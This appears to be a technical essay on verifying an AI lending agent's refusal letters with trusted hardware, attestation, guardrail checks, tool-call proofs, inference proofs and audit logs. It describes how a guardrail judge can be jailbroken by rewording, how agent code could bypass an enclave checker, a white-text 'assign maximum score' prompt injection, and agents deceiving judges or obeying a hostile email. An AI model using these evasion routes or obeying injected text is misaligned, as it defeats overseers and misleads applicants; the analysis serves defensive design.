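- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner certify its machines, but only for SGX and TDX.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Registration requires evidence such as a visit by members, and a majority of them must approve it.

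The certificate has to come from someone other than the lender. Sakurai suggests that financial institutions could certify their own machines, which makes sense when a bank wants to know that its data stay on its own hardware. In A's case, a certificate from the lender would only confirm that the lender has the machine.

TEE Anchor also assumes that the certifying organisation keeps its machines physically secure and buys them from a safe source. If the lender once owned a server and later sold it to the cloud company, the lender might have kept a key. Sakurai notes that an organisation can reset some of these secrets before using a machine, for example with SGX's factory reset. But the Milan chips' root secret is fused into the silicon, so a verifier should reject any Milan server that the lender has ever controlled.

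### Trust in the chip maker

Even if someone trustworthy holds the machine, A's verifier still relies on Intel or AMD. The manufacturer controls the root key, so it could certify a signing key that doesn't belong to a real chip. Neither company has an obvious reason to do this for a lender. A design mistake is a more realistic worry, and outsiders have limited ways to find one.

Singh and colleagues warn that TEE vendors' claims are hard to validate because their designs are proprietary and closed. Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance to be that hardware is hard to audit. That assessment covers cases such as international agreements, where a government may distrust a foreign chip maker much more than A distrusts AMD.

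Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD for their 2026 research partly because it publishes documentation and reference code. They found the equivalent analysis of Intel infeasible because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published Intel version of Fabricked is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

The vendors also decide which attacks count as failures of their product, though they sometimes fix flaws that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such flaw, for which the company released fixes in late 2025.

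### Patches and revocation

A patch helps A only if her verifier can tell that the machine has it. After researchers found a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates, AMD released a fix that a virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report. But not every fix raises the version number. For the flaw AMD fixed in late 2025, a separate bit in the platform information indicates the fix, and AMD notes that the boot loader's version number did not change in the Milan package. A verifier that checked only for a minimum version could fail to notice that the fix was missing.

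A manufacturer can also know about a flaw before verifiers do. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. During those eight months, a verifier that followed every published recommendation could still have accepted forged reports.

If an attacker steals a signing key, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, but only if it knows which key was stolen. A lender that extracted the key from its own machine won't report the theft. Even when a compromise is known, Sakurai expects a delay while someone notifies the manufacturer and the manufacturer updates its revocation list. An organisation that issues its own machine certificates can revoke one faster.

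A replacement key may not help for long. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each security update, but an update doesn't remove the weakness behind the physical attacks, so an owner could extract the new key too. On Milan, an attacker with the root secret can calculate the keys for later firmware versions. The verifier's only option is then to stop accepting that chip.

### Reports from two vendors' hardware

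*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* describes supporting both Intel and AMD as a defence, because if one vendor's supply chain were compromised, proofs from the other's hardware would still be valid. The lender could run each clause check on both vendors' hardware and send A's verifier two reports. The audit firm would have to publish a reference measurement for each vendor's version of the check, and the verifier would accept the result only if both reports were valid and gave the same verdict.

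This would be a good defence against a flaw that affects only AMD, such as Fabricked, but it is much weaker if the lender owns both machines. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lender forges each report. If the forgeries were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25%. But a lender willing to attack one server would probably attack the other, so the chance of both could be close to 5%.

Having unrelated organisations run the two machines would help more, for example an Intel server in a cloud and an AMD server at an audit firm. The lender would then need both organisations to cooperate in the fraud or fail to prevent it. Using both machines for every refused loan is probably excessive, but the lender could use the second for a random sample that A's verifier selects.

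### Reports signed before a breach

Suppose A's verifier accepted the lender's report in June 2026, and a year later the manufacturer revokes the key that signed it. The revocation alone doesn't show that the report was false. How far the report can still be trusted depends on when someone could first have stolen the key and who has kept the report since.

A report that the verifier stored on arrival can't have been forged with a key stolen later. But if only the lender kept a copy, nobody can tell the original from a recent forgery, because the lender still knows the old nonce, application and letter. Recording a hash of each report in a public register, like the one that TRACE records link to, would solve this by showing that the report existed by a certain date.

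Proving when a report was made doesn't help if the theft was already possible then. Shen and Qin's attack begins with a flaw in code that AMD built permanently into Milan chips, so those chips were never safe from it. The DDR5 weakness is also part of the hardware. Any older report from an affected machine in the lender's custody is therefore open to doubt, although the existence of an attack doesn't prove that the lender used it.

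To prepare for this, the contract should require the lender to send each report to the verifier immediately and to keep the application, the letter and the scoring model. It should also specify that a report from compromised hardware counts as unproven until someone repeats the check on a machine outside the lender's control. If the check is deterministic, repeating it will settle the verdict, provided that the verifier has held a hash of the scoring model from the start and can confirm that the lender hasn't replaced the model. Like a late nonce, the repeat can't establish that the original check ran before A's letter went out.

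## Running the clause check on an agent's decisions

The lender's clause check may give the wrong verdict on A's letter even if nobody has attacked the cloud server it runs on. The program can assess the letter incorrectly, or the agent's code can bypass the program from inside the enclave. The size of these risks depends on where the agent, its language model and the check run, and on when the check takes place.

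### Holding the refusal until the check has run

The lender's enclave could handle each application as follows:

1. It receives the application *x* and the verifier's nonce *n*.
2. It passes *x* to the agent, which calls the scoring model and returns a decision *y* and a letter *e*.
3. It holds both, so the refusal doesn't take effect and A gets no letter yet.
4. It runs the clause check: *r* = Check(*x*, *y*, *e*).
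5. If *r* is a pass, it marks the decision and the letter for release. If *r* is a fail, it blocks both and asks the agent for a new draft or sends the file to a member of staff.
6. It computes the commitment *d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *y*, *e*, *r*).
7. It obtains the signed attestation report and releases the letter and the report together.

The enclave has to hold back the decision as well as the letter. If it blocked only the letter, A's refusal would take effect without an explanation, putting the lender in breach of part (a). The 24-hour period in part (b) keeps running while the letter is blocked, so the program needs a limit on redrafts, after which a person takes over.

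### A checker around an agent whose model runs elsewhere

Jin and colleagues built a working system that is close to this procedure but uses a safety guardrail instead of the clause check. They put OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and chats on its developer's behalf, into an AWS Nitro Enclave. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the agent could reach it only through a small program inside. That program applied the guardrail to everything that passed through, including tool calls.

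The tests covered two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It was tested with examples from ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web. It was tested with questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Slowdown |
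|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering a ToxicChat prompt | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering a FacTool question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The slowdown comes from encryption and from relaying network traffic in and out of the enclave. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but the mean of all four rows is about 30%. Both figures are rough because the times varied so much between runs. Making a report adds about 98 milliseconds on top of this slowdown.

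The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, while a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104. The enclave's server costs 18.5 times as much mainly because a Nitro Enclave keeps its whole runtime, including a Linux kernel, in memory. Over a full month, that is about $140 instead of $8, which is a small difference for a lender.

Verification detected all 210 changes that Jin and colleagues made in their tampering tests. But in these tests they did not try to get a bad answer past an unmodified guardrail, which would leave the measurement, signature and commitment valid.

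In the version for the chat service Telegram, the agent could decide when to request a report. In one example, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advised against it and attached an attestation. Leaving that choice to the agent is convenient in a chat, but under an explainability clause the program should request a report for every refusal.

### A correctly executed check with the wrong verdict

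Jin and colleagues also measured the guardrails' recall and precision. Recall is the share of items in a category that the guardrail labels correctly, and precision is the share of its labels for that category that are correct.

| Guardrail and label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3, safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki, non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
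| Loki, factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content. Someone who receives a pass will care more about how often a pass is wrong. Llama Guard 3 was wrong about 13% of the content it labelled safe, and Loki was wrong about 26% of the content it labelled factual. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

The lender could add a judging model to its clause check to catch misleading letters. If the judge were as accurate as Llama Guard 3 was here, and 50 of 1,000 letters were misleading, it would block 27 of those 50 and about 105 good letters. The other 23 misleading letters would pass, and each applicant who received one would get a valid report with the verdict "passed". Better hardware would not change how many misleading letters pass, because the enclave would already be running the judge exactly as intended.

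In this experiment, the judge, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only sending the request and acting on the reply. Jin and colleagues point out that the published code shows which services the program calls, and they leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust those services.

Deterministic checks can be wrong too. Suppose an applicant earns £2,400 every four weeks and pays £1,000 a month on debts. She has 13 paydays a year, so her monthly income is £2,600 and her debt ratio is 38%, below the limit of 40%. The lender's developer forgets about four-weekly pay and treats £2,400 as a month's income, which gives a ratio of 42%. If the same developer wrote the clause check, the check will contain the same mistake and confirm the letter. An outside reviewer with a few worked cases might catch this, but attestation can't. Duddu and colleagues write in their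 paper on *Laminator* that attestation guarantees which computations took place, not that they were correct.

### A public checker can be studied

A verifier needs to know what the measured program does, so Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source. The operator can then also study the code and look for bad answers the guardrail lets through. Jin and colleagues call this jailbreaking the guardrail. In their example, a financial news agent misleads its users while presenting a valid proof with every answer.

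How much this matters depends on the rule. If the clause check compares the reason code in the letter with the factor that ranks highest under an agreed formula, reading the source code doesn't help the lender cheat, because the letter passes only if it names that factor. A judging model is easier to fool because its verdict depends on wording. If it passes a misleading letter 46% of the time and each rewording is an independent try, at least one of three versions will pass with probability 1 − 0.54³, or 84%. Rewordings of one letter aren't independent, but someone who searches deliberately can do better than chance. If the judging model is public, the lender can run this search on its own computer and send the enclave only a version that passes.

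An honest lender can get the same result. If the clause check returns a failed letter with reasons and the agent redrafts until it passes, the process selects for letters that satisfy the judge. The program should therefore include the number of drafts in the commitment, so that A's verifier can see whether a letter passed on the first attempt or after many.

Jin and colleagues propose that verifiers accept only guardrails that count as best practice. They expect researchers to establish which ones qualify through shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them, since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code. This could work for safety filters that many developers use. For explanation letters, researchers would first need a shared collection of examples with known faults.

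Another option is to keep the judge's instructions secret. An audit firm that A trusts could write them, send them encrypted to the enclave and publish their hash. The program would include this hash in *d*, like any other setting that it loads after launch. The lender could still probe the judge by submitting letters, so the program would have to limit the number of submissions. A would not be able to read the instructions and would have to rely on the audit firm.

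The lender wants to keep its agent private, and A wants the check to be public. These aims conflict only where the check relies on judgement, so a sensible division is to publish all the deterministic rules and hide only the judge's instructions and test examples.

### Agent code inside the enclave

The second weakness Jin and colleagues name is that the private, unmeasured agent may interfere with the checker if it can execute commands. In their design, a small server inside the enclave accepts a text and returns an attestation document for it. The text has normally passed through the guardrail first, because that is the agent's only route to a language model. But an agent that could run its own script might send the server a text the guardrail had never seen, and the measurement would still match.

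They propose to fix every such vulnerability in the measured program and to restrict the private agent to prompts, which are instructions the enclave never executes as code. This would remove much of what makes OpenClaw useful, but the lender's agent needs only its instructions, the scoring model and a way to write letters. The restriction stops the agent from bypassing the check, but the agent can still deceive a judging model, because its private instructions can describe how to word a letter so that the judge approves it.

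The lender can add further barriers. *Attestable Audits* runs both the model and the audit code in a sandbox inside the enclave, so that malicious code in either can't alter earlier measurements. Running the clause check in a second enclave gives the strongest separation, and it also means that only the check can request a report with its measurement. Separation matters more as operators run more software together. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a Trusted Agent Platform that places several agents in one protected virtual machine, applies a policy to every tool call and logs a token for each action. A flaw in one of those agents could affect the records of all of them.

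### The model inside the enclave too

If the lender uses a model whose weights it can obtain, it can also run the model in protected hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For a single answer, the report binds hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) and the response, and can include a token from the GPU. For a conversation, it also binds the history. Including the history suits an agent, because the refusal of A depends on what the scoring model returned just before.

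With Llama-3.1-8B, a single question took 43 seconds with attestation and 15 without, and hashing the model took 27 of the 43 seconds. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without. The added time was about the same as for one question because the system hashed the model once and produced one report for the whole session.

The lender could get this saving by hashing the model when loading it and reusing the hash for as long as the model stays in protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues apply the same reasoning to datasets that fit in memory. The lender shouldn't get the saving by handling 50 applicants in one session, since each applicant's file would then become part of the context for the next decision.

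With this design, A's file doesn't have to go to an outside model provider, and the report contains evidence about the model. The design doesn't make the clause check more accurate. If the judge misses 46% of misleading letters, it will miss them wherever the agent's model runs.

### A proof for every tool call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose checking each of an agent's actions before it happens. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can act on the world only through the tools listed in its contract. With every tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. A program checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but that work is left to the agent, which doesn't have to be trusted because the program can easily check the result.

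In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so there is no proof that it meets the minimum and the booking fails. An "expert", a model and prompt that both sides fixed at signing, then rates the hotel 5. When the agent asks again for a better rating, it gets the recorded 5. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and its attempt to do so also fails. The Airlock can block these actions without identifying the commission as a motive or the email as an attack.

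The statement to prove has a precise form. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the contract, and let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that calling the tool with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state *s*′. The call is admissible if both of these hold:

- there is some *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)
- for every *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), *C*(*s*′) is true

Without the first condition, a call with no modelled outcome would pass automatically, since "every outcome is acceptable" is trivially true when there are no outcomes. The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof must cover every compliant state that would look the same to the agent. The proof must also allow for changes that occur while the Airlock checks it.

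For the lender, *C* could require every recorded refusal to name the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. A is 8 points below that average on debt and 19 points below it on time at address. A call that sends a letter citing debt would need a proof that 8 is greater than 19. No such proof exists, so the letter can't be sent. If the letter cites time at address, the proof only has to show that 19 is greater than 8.

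An ordinary program could make that comparison without any proof, so the lender gains little here. Proofs are more useful when a rule depends on hidden information or on what might happen next. The lender could, however, immediately use the control step that the Airlock runs between the agent's calls, which can take corrective action before a deadline. If the agent had produced no acceptable letter after 20 hours, the control step could pass the file to a clerk.

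Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold for any agent, even a malicious one, if their assumptions about the tools, the proof checker and the Airlock are true. They also checked their proofs by computer, using Lean 4. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time and at an acceptable cost. They also warn that a contract can omit an obvious requirement, such as that the dates of a flight and a hotel match.

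Two claims by Ciliberto and colleagues need qualification for a case like A's. They write that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties verify its software by remote attestation. That is too broad if the lender is the host, since it could extract an attestation key from its own server. They also treat an expert's verdict as the truth. The parties could appoint an expert to decide whether a letter is honest, but the proof would then establish only that the expert approved it. They acknowledge that the presentation of evidence can sway an expert. Their system also doesn't examine the agent's internal workings to determine why it acted.

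### Auditing a model before use

An operator can also have a model tested once, before it makes any decisions. *Attestable Audits* describes how to do this when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and test data.
2. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the tests.
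3. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave compares its hash with the audited one and stops if they differ.
4. Each answer comes with a report that links the model, its score, the question and the response.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside any enclave. According to the paper, protected GPUs should bring the overhead down to as little as 5 times.

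*Laminator* produces similar evidence in the form of "property cards". Developers already publish cards that describe a model's accuracy or training data, and Duddu and colleagues compute these properties inside SGX so that readers don't have to trust the developer's claims. Measuring accuracy this way added at most 0.35% to the running time. For a single prediction by a small model trained on census data, the hardware report took about 29 milliseconds, while the prediction, including its input and output, took less than one. Having the hardware attest a key once and then signing with that key reduced the added time from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to language models, where attesting the result of a standard knowledge test added 0.9–2.5% to the running time when the test data fitted in memory.

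The lender's customers could also use the templates in *Laminator*'s verifier, which list the statements allowed for each enclave measurement. If the template for the clause check allows only "rules 1 to 4 passed", a report with the verdict "compliant" fails verification.

An audit score describes a model's average behaviour and can't show whether A's letter is one of the exceptions. It adds little to part (c), because the clause check can test every letter directly. An audit would be more useful for measuring the judging model. The auditor could collect 500 letters, including 100 that human readers have found misleading, and run the judge on them in an enclave. If the judge caught 54 of the 100, A's verifier would know that the judge's recall was about 54%, give or take 10 percentage points. The lender couldn't tune its letters to the test because the auditor would keep the examples secret.

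The audited hash doesn't cover the agent's instructions, so the lender could pass the audit and then tell the same model always to cite the debt ratio. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a check for this, which compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions before the model runs, and stops the run if any of them differ. So far the check exists only as a simulation, unsigned and inside a single process.

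An audit can also miss differences between a compressed model and the full one. *Attestable Audits* lets an owner audit the compressed model and use the result as evidence about the full one, but in its tests the compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%. A contract should therefore require the lender to use the exact version that the auditor tested.

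### A grant agency's evaluations

Bicakci's design for grant agencies shows how public administration might combine these pieces. The language model's scores and justifications go to a human panel, which decides who gets the money.

Here an applicant could attack the model by hiding the words "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page, which the model will read but people won't see. A cleaning program therefore reduces each file to its readable text before the model receives it, and records anything suspicious in a report for the auditor. The lender's agent is open to the same attack if it reads free text from applicants. The agent could also attack the lender's judging model by writing instructions to it in the letter.

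The signed bundle for each proposal includes a trusted timestamp and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the full input to the model. An applicant who suspects that the agency dropped a chapter can appeal. The auditor then hashes the original file, repeats the cleaning and compares both results with the bundle. The auditor must repeat the cleaning because the cleaning program runs outside the enclave, where a dishonest employee could alter it. The applicant should also supply her own copy of the file, since the agency's copy might have been altered.

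The agency signs a list of approved rubric hashes when it adopts its policy and publishes the list to show which rubric was in force. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains this list and would prefer an independent body to hold it. A hash doesn't show whether a rubric is fair, so someone outside the agency also has to read the rubric.

The bundle may not explain the outcome, because the human panel can reject a proposal for reasons the model never mentioned. The applicant would then have a genuine record of the model's justifications, but they would be unrelated to the decision. If a clause requires the agency to explain the decision, the panel must also record its own reasons. Bicakci's paper describes an architecture but reports no measurements, and it advises agencies to measure the slowdown in their own systems.

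### Choosing a design for the lender

| Design | Inside the enclave | When it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker around an outside model | Checker and the agent's own code | Before each answer | The judge errs, agent code interferes, or the provider runs another model |
| Checker and model together | Checker, agent and model | Before each answer | The judge errs or agent code interferes |
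| Proof for each tool call | Airlock and agent | Before each action | The contract omits something, or the agent finds no proof in time |
| One-time audit | Model and tests | Before use | A particular letter is bad despite a good score |

The lender should start with a checker around an outside model, but put the clause check in its own enclave and limit it to deterministic rules. This design covers parts (a) to (c) for the scoring model, works with any language model the lender uses, and gives A's verifier only a short program to review. If the contract also requires a judgement about misleading wording, the lender can add a judging model whose error rate an auditor has measured. The attestation report should then list the judging model's result separately from the rule results, so that A can tell which is which.

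The lender should also copy the Airlock's control over tools. Its loan system could require every refusal to carry a signature from the enclave that runs the clause check, so an agent that skipped the check couldn't refuse anyone. The lender's staff could still change the loan system to accept unsigned refusals.

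## Which model ran and which decisions were covered

A clause check can work perfectly and still test only what the lender sends it. The fourth premise therefore needs its own evidence. It combines three claims: the model behind the decision is the one the lender named (identity), every refusal went through the check (coverage), and the figures entering the enclave were correct (truth of inputs). The report on A's refusal can be valid even if any of these claims is false.

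### Hashing the model's weights

A hash of a language model's weight file identifies the model exactly. If the lender packs the weights into the enclave's image, the measurement *m* covers them. Large models usually load after the program starts, so the measured program has to hash the weight file. It can then stop if the hash differs from one written into its code, or include the hash in the commitment *d*. A quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, has a different hash even if it gives nearly the same answers.

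The verifier needs a reference hash, which anyone can compute for a model with published weights. But the lender's scoring model is secret, so its hash can only show that the lender used the same model for A as for other applicants, or the same one that an auditor tested. The commitment should also cover the agent's instructions and settings, which a hash of the weights leaves out.

Monitoring an agent's behavior is a poor substitute for checking a hash of its model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulated replacing an agent's model with another that still did the agent's job. The swap was stopped in every trial that included a comparison of the models and in none that didn't.

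### A model behind an outside service

If the agent uses a commercial model service, the enclave never holds the weights. The program can confirm that it reached the provider's server and record the model name given in the reply, but A's verifier has to trust the provider that the name is correct.

Providers can save money by serving a smaller or quantized model in place of the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a customer could notice the substitution.

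| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the full model's texts from a quantized copy's | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model for its size or whether it is quantized | Correct less than 5% of the time |
| Compare the statistical distribution of answers | With 20% of requests going to the quantized copy, the test raised an alarm about as often as for an honest provider |
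| Run standard benchmarks | Similar scores, for example 78.2% and 77.8% on a knowledge test for Llama-3-70B |
| Compare answers word for word with a local copy, with random choice switched off | No exact match in 100 queries, so a mismatch is not evidence of substitution |

Cruder substitutions are easier to catch. Methods in earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. But a provider can recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

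Newer tests are meant to measure partial substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a service with a reference fingerprint of the claimed model and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. Even with a perfect estimate of that share, A would not know which model handled her application.

Model substitution seems to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit in which 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a fingerprint check. A lender that buys directly from the model's developer probably faces less risk.

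Guan proposes that the service sign a statement linking each request to its response. This would let A's verifier detect whether a lender edited the model's answer on its way back. According to the paper's list of non-goals, the signature does not prove which weights or hardware the service used, that the service added no hidden instructions, or that the answer is true. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer made the statement.

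Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust remedy. With Llama-3-8B on an H100, they measured a throughput loss of 3% for 64 simultaneous requests and 15% for a single request. The provider would have to adopt the hardware, and verifiers would need trustworthy hashes of the model and the software that runs it, neither of which the lender can arrange alone.

### Proofs of inference

A provider without TEEs could prove mathematically that the stated model produced the answer. A full zero-knowledge proof checks the entire computation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) puts the time at about 120 seconds per interaction. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) cites about 15 minutes for zkLLM, a proof system for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

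Such delays would make a chat service unusable, but the lender has 24 hours to send A's letter. The lender's problem would be the total computing time. For 1,000 refusals with one model call each, the proofs would take about 33 hours at the lower figure and 250 hours at the higher one.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the computation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation. Their protocol works as follows:

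1. The server runs the model and commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. This hashes the entries in groups, then hashes those hashes, until a single one, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root.
2. The client picks a random output neuron *j* and asks for its activation *a*ⱼ and the activations *a*ᵢ of the neurons that feed into it.
3. Using the stated model's weights *w*ᵢⱼ, it checks that *a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ), where φ is a fixed function.
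4. It picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Checking unconnected neurons at random would be simpler but weaker. In the paper's experiments, a false computation typically differed from a genuine one only in late layers, so it would probably pass a check in an early layer. A path from output to input must go through the late layers, and it ends at the true input, which the server can't change.

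In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a model with very different behaviour. But the guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. It covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially, so the test might miss a quantized copy or a model retrained to treat one group of applicants slightly worse. Experiments support the claim that a cheating server can't construct a convincing false computation, but it remains a conjecture. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

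Repeated checks help detect regular cheating. If one check had a 10% chance of detecting a false computation, 50 independent checks of false computations would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of detecting at least one. A provider that substituted the model only for A would still have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

### Re-running a decision

Giving the stated model the same application again would give A's verifier much weaker evidence than a proof that the lender used that model. Language models normally choose each token at random, according to probabilities they calculate. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a 70% probability for A's file. Re-running the same model would then approve her 30% of the time, so an approval wouldn't show that the lender used another model. A second refusal wouldn't prove much either, since many models might refuse her.

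The lender can record the random seed or make the model always choose the most likely token, but the rounding and batching differences that Kadaboina describes would remain. Zhou compared repeated outputs from nine models at seven providers, using a character-level match score in which 1 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Whether a re-run is useful therefore depends heavily on which model the lender buys.

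Zhou proposes accepting outputs that are similar enough and testing many of them. If a substitute passes *n* independent tests, then with confidence 1 − α it differs noticeably from the stated model on at most this share of similar inputs:

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

At 99% confidence, 50 tests lower ε to about 9%, and 200 tests lower it to 2.3%. At 9%, about 90 of 1,000 refusals could still be altered outputs. The tests must also resemble the lender's real work, and the provider must not be able to tell that they are tests. An auditor can meet both conditions by choosing past refusals at random after the lender has committed to the records of those refusals.

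Refusal letters are difficult to test this way because they are prose. Zhou found that agents writing code could reproduce their output perfectly, but lowered the threshold for prose to 0.10. The average match between different providers was 0.114, which is slightly above that threshold, although the paper describes it as well below, so a letter from a different model might pass. Zhou combines four measures of similarity to improve detection, but A's verifier shouldn't treat a similar letter as evidence of which model wrote it.

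The lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the scoring model to make the decision and the language model only to write the letter. The scoring model gives the same result each time, so the clause check can confirm that the refusal follows from the score, whichever language model the provider used.

### Tools that arrive after approval

An agent's decisions can change while its weights stay the same. Zhou describes an agent that is approved to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials remain valid because they identify the agent, not its tools. Zhou points out that running the agent in a TEE doesn't remove this threat. In the loan case, an agent with a new search tool might find A's social media posts and refuse her because of them, and the attestation report would still show the expected model hash.

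Zhou's remedy is a certificate containing a hash of the approved tools. Before each access to a protected resource, a program hashes the current tools and denies access if the result doesn't match the certificate. A person or organisation then has to approve the change. For open-source tools the hash covers the code, but for closed ones it covers only a public description, so a supplier could alter a closed tool without changing the hash.

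The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions only once, when a request first enters a group of cooperating organisations. It checks permissions at every tool call but doesn't repeat the comparison for other agents that later receive the request. If the lender's first agent passed A's file to a second agent that assessed her income, the second could run any model. The paper recommends checking each receiving agent in a real deployment. The lender could do this by adding every agent's model and tool hashes to the commitment for each refusal.

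### 940 reports for 1,000 refusals

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people in a month and gives an auditor 940 valid reports, all with passing verdicts. Its staff handled the other 60 applications on an ordinary server without the clause check, and some of those applicants never got a letter. The auditor can check every signature, measurement and commitment without finding a problem, because the reports contain no information about those 60 refusals.

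The lender's enclave could number its reports. If the lender hid report 512 because the letter failed, the auditor would notice the gap between 511 and 513. But numbering would not reveal the 60 refusals that never entered the enclave, because the reports would still run from 1 to 940 without a gap.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the distinction between occurrence and completeness in financial auditing to this problem. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the record includes every event. Signatures can support occurrence, but testing completeness requires a record that the agent doesn't write.

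A credit agency could supply such a record if the lender requests a credit file for every application. Say the agency lists 2,500 applicants for the month, and bank records show that 1,500 of them received loans. That leaves 1,000 people, of whom 940 have reports. Some of the remaining 60 may have withdrawn or still be waiting, so the auditor has to ask them.

The auditor should match individual applicants, not just totals. Otherwise the lender could bring its total to 1,000 reports by running the check on 60 invented applicants. Zhao recommends comparing the records in both directions, which would reveal refusals without reports and reports without real applicants.

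A random sample can be enough to detect the problem, but only if the auditor draws it from the agency's list of 1,000 people without loans, because the lender's 940 reports include none of the 60. A sample of 50 from the agency's list has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) calls the share of relevant actions that appear in a record the action coverage rate. The lender's is 94%, but nobody can calculate it from the lender's reports alone because they don't reveal the total of 1,000.

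Zhao also shows that confirming a claim of full coverage takes more evidence than refuting it. In a hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. One delivered email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval log is complete for that period. If the log is missing, the claim is "undecidable" for that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email. Likewise, one applicant whose refusal never went through the check is enough to refute the lender's claim.

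*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses no outside record but describes its evidence records as "complete by construction" for every decision. That can be true of decisions made inside the architecture, but the lender made the 60 refusals outside it.

### Receipts and append-only logs

Outside services could also provide signed records. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. In the loan case, the credit agency would sign a receipt for each file it released and encrypt it for the auditor instead of the owner. The lender couldn't forge a receipt without the agency's key or withdraw one from the public log.

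A set of genuine receipts may still be incomplete. If the lender refuses someone without requesting a credit file, the agency has nothing to sign. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and lists it as unsolved. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, so a regulator or the contract would probably have to require them.

The log should be append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. The usual design is a Merkle tree with a published root. To prove that a report is in a log of 940 entries, the operator needs to reveal only about ten hashes. Independent witnesses sign each new root, which makes it hard for the operator to show different versions of the log to different people. *MemLineage* (2026) uses such a tree for an agent's memory. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason and leaves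 the original in place.

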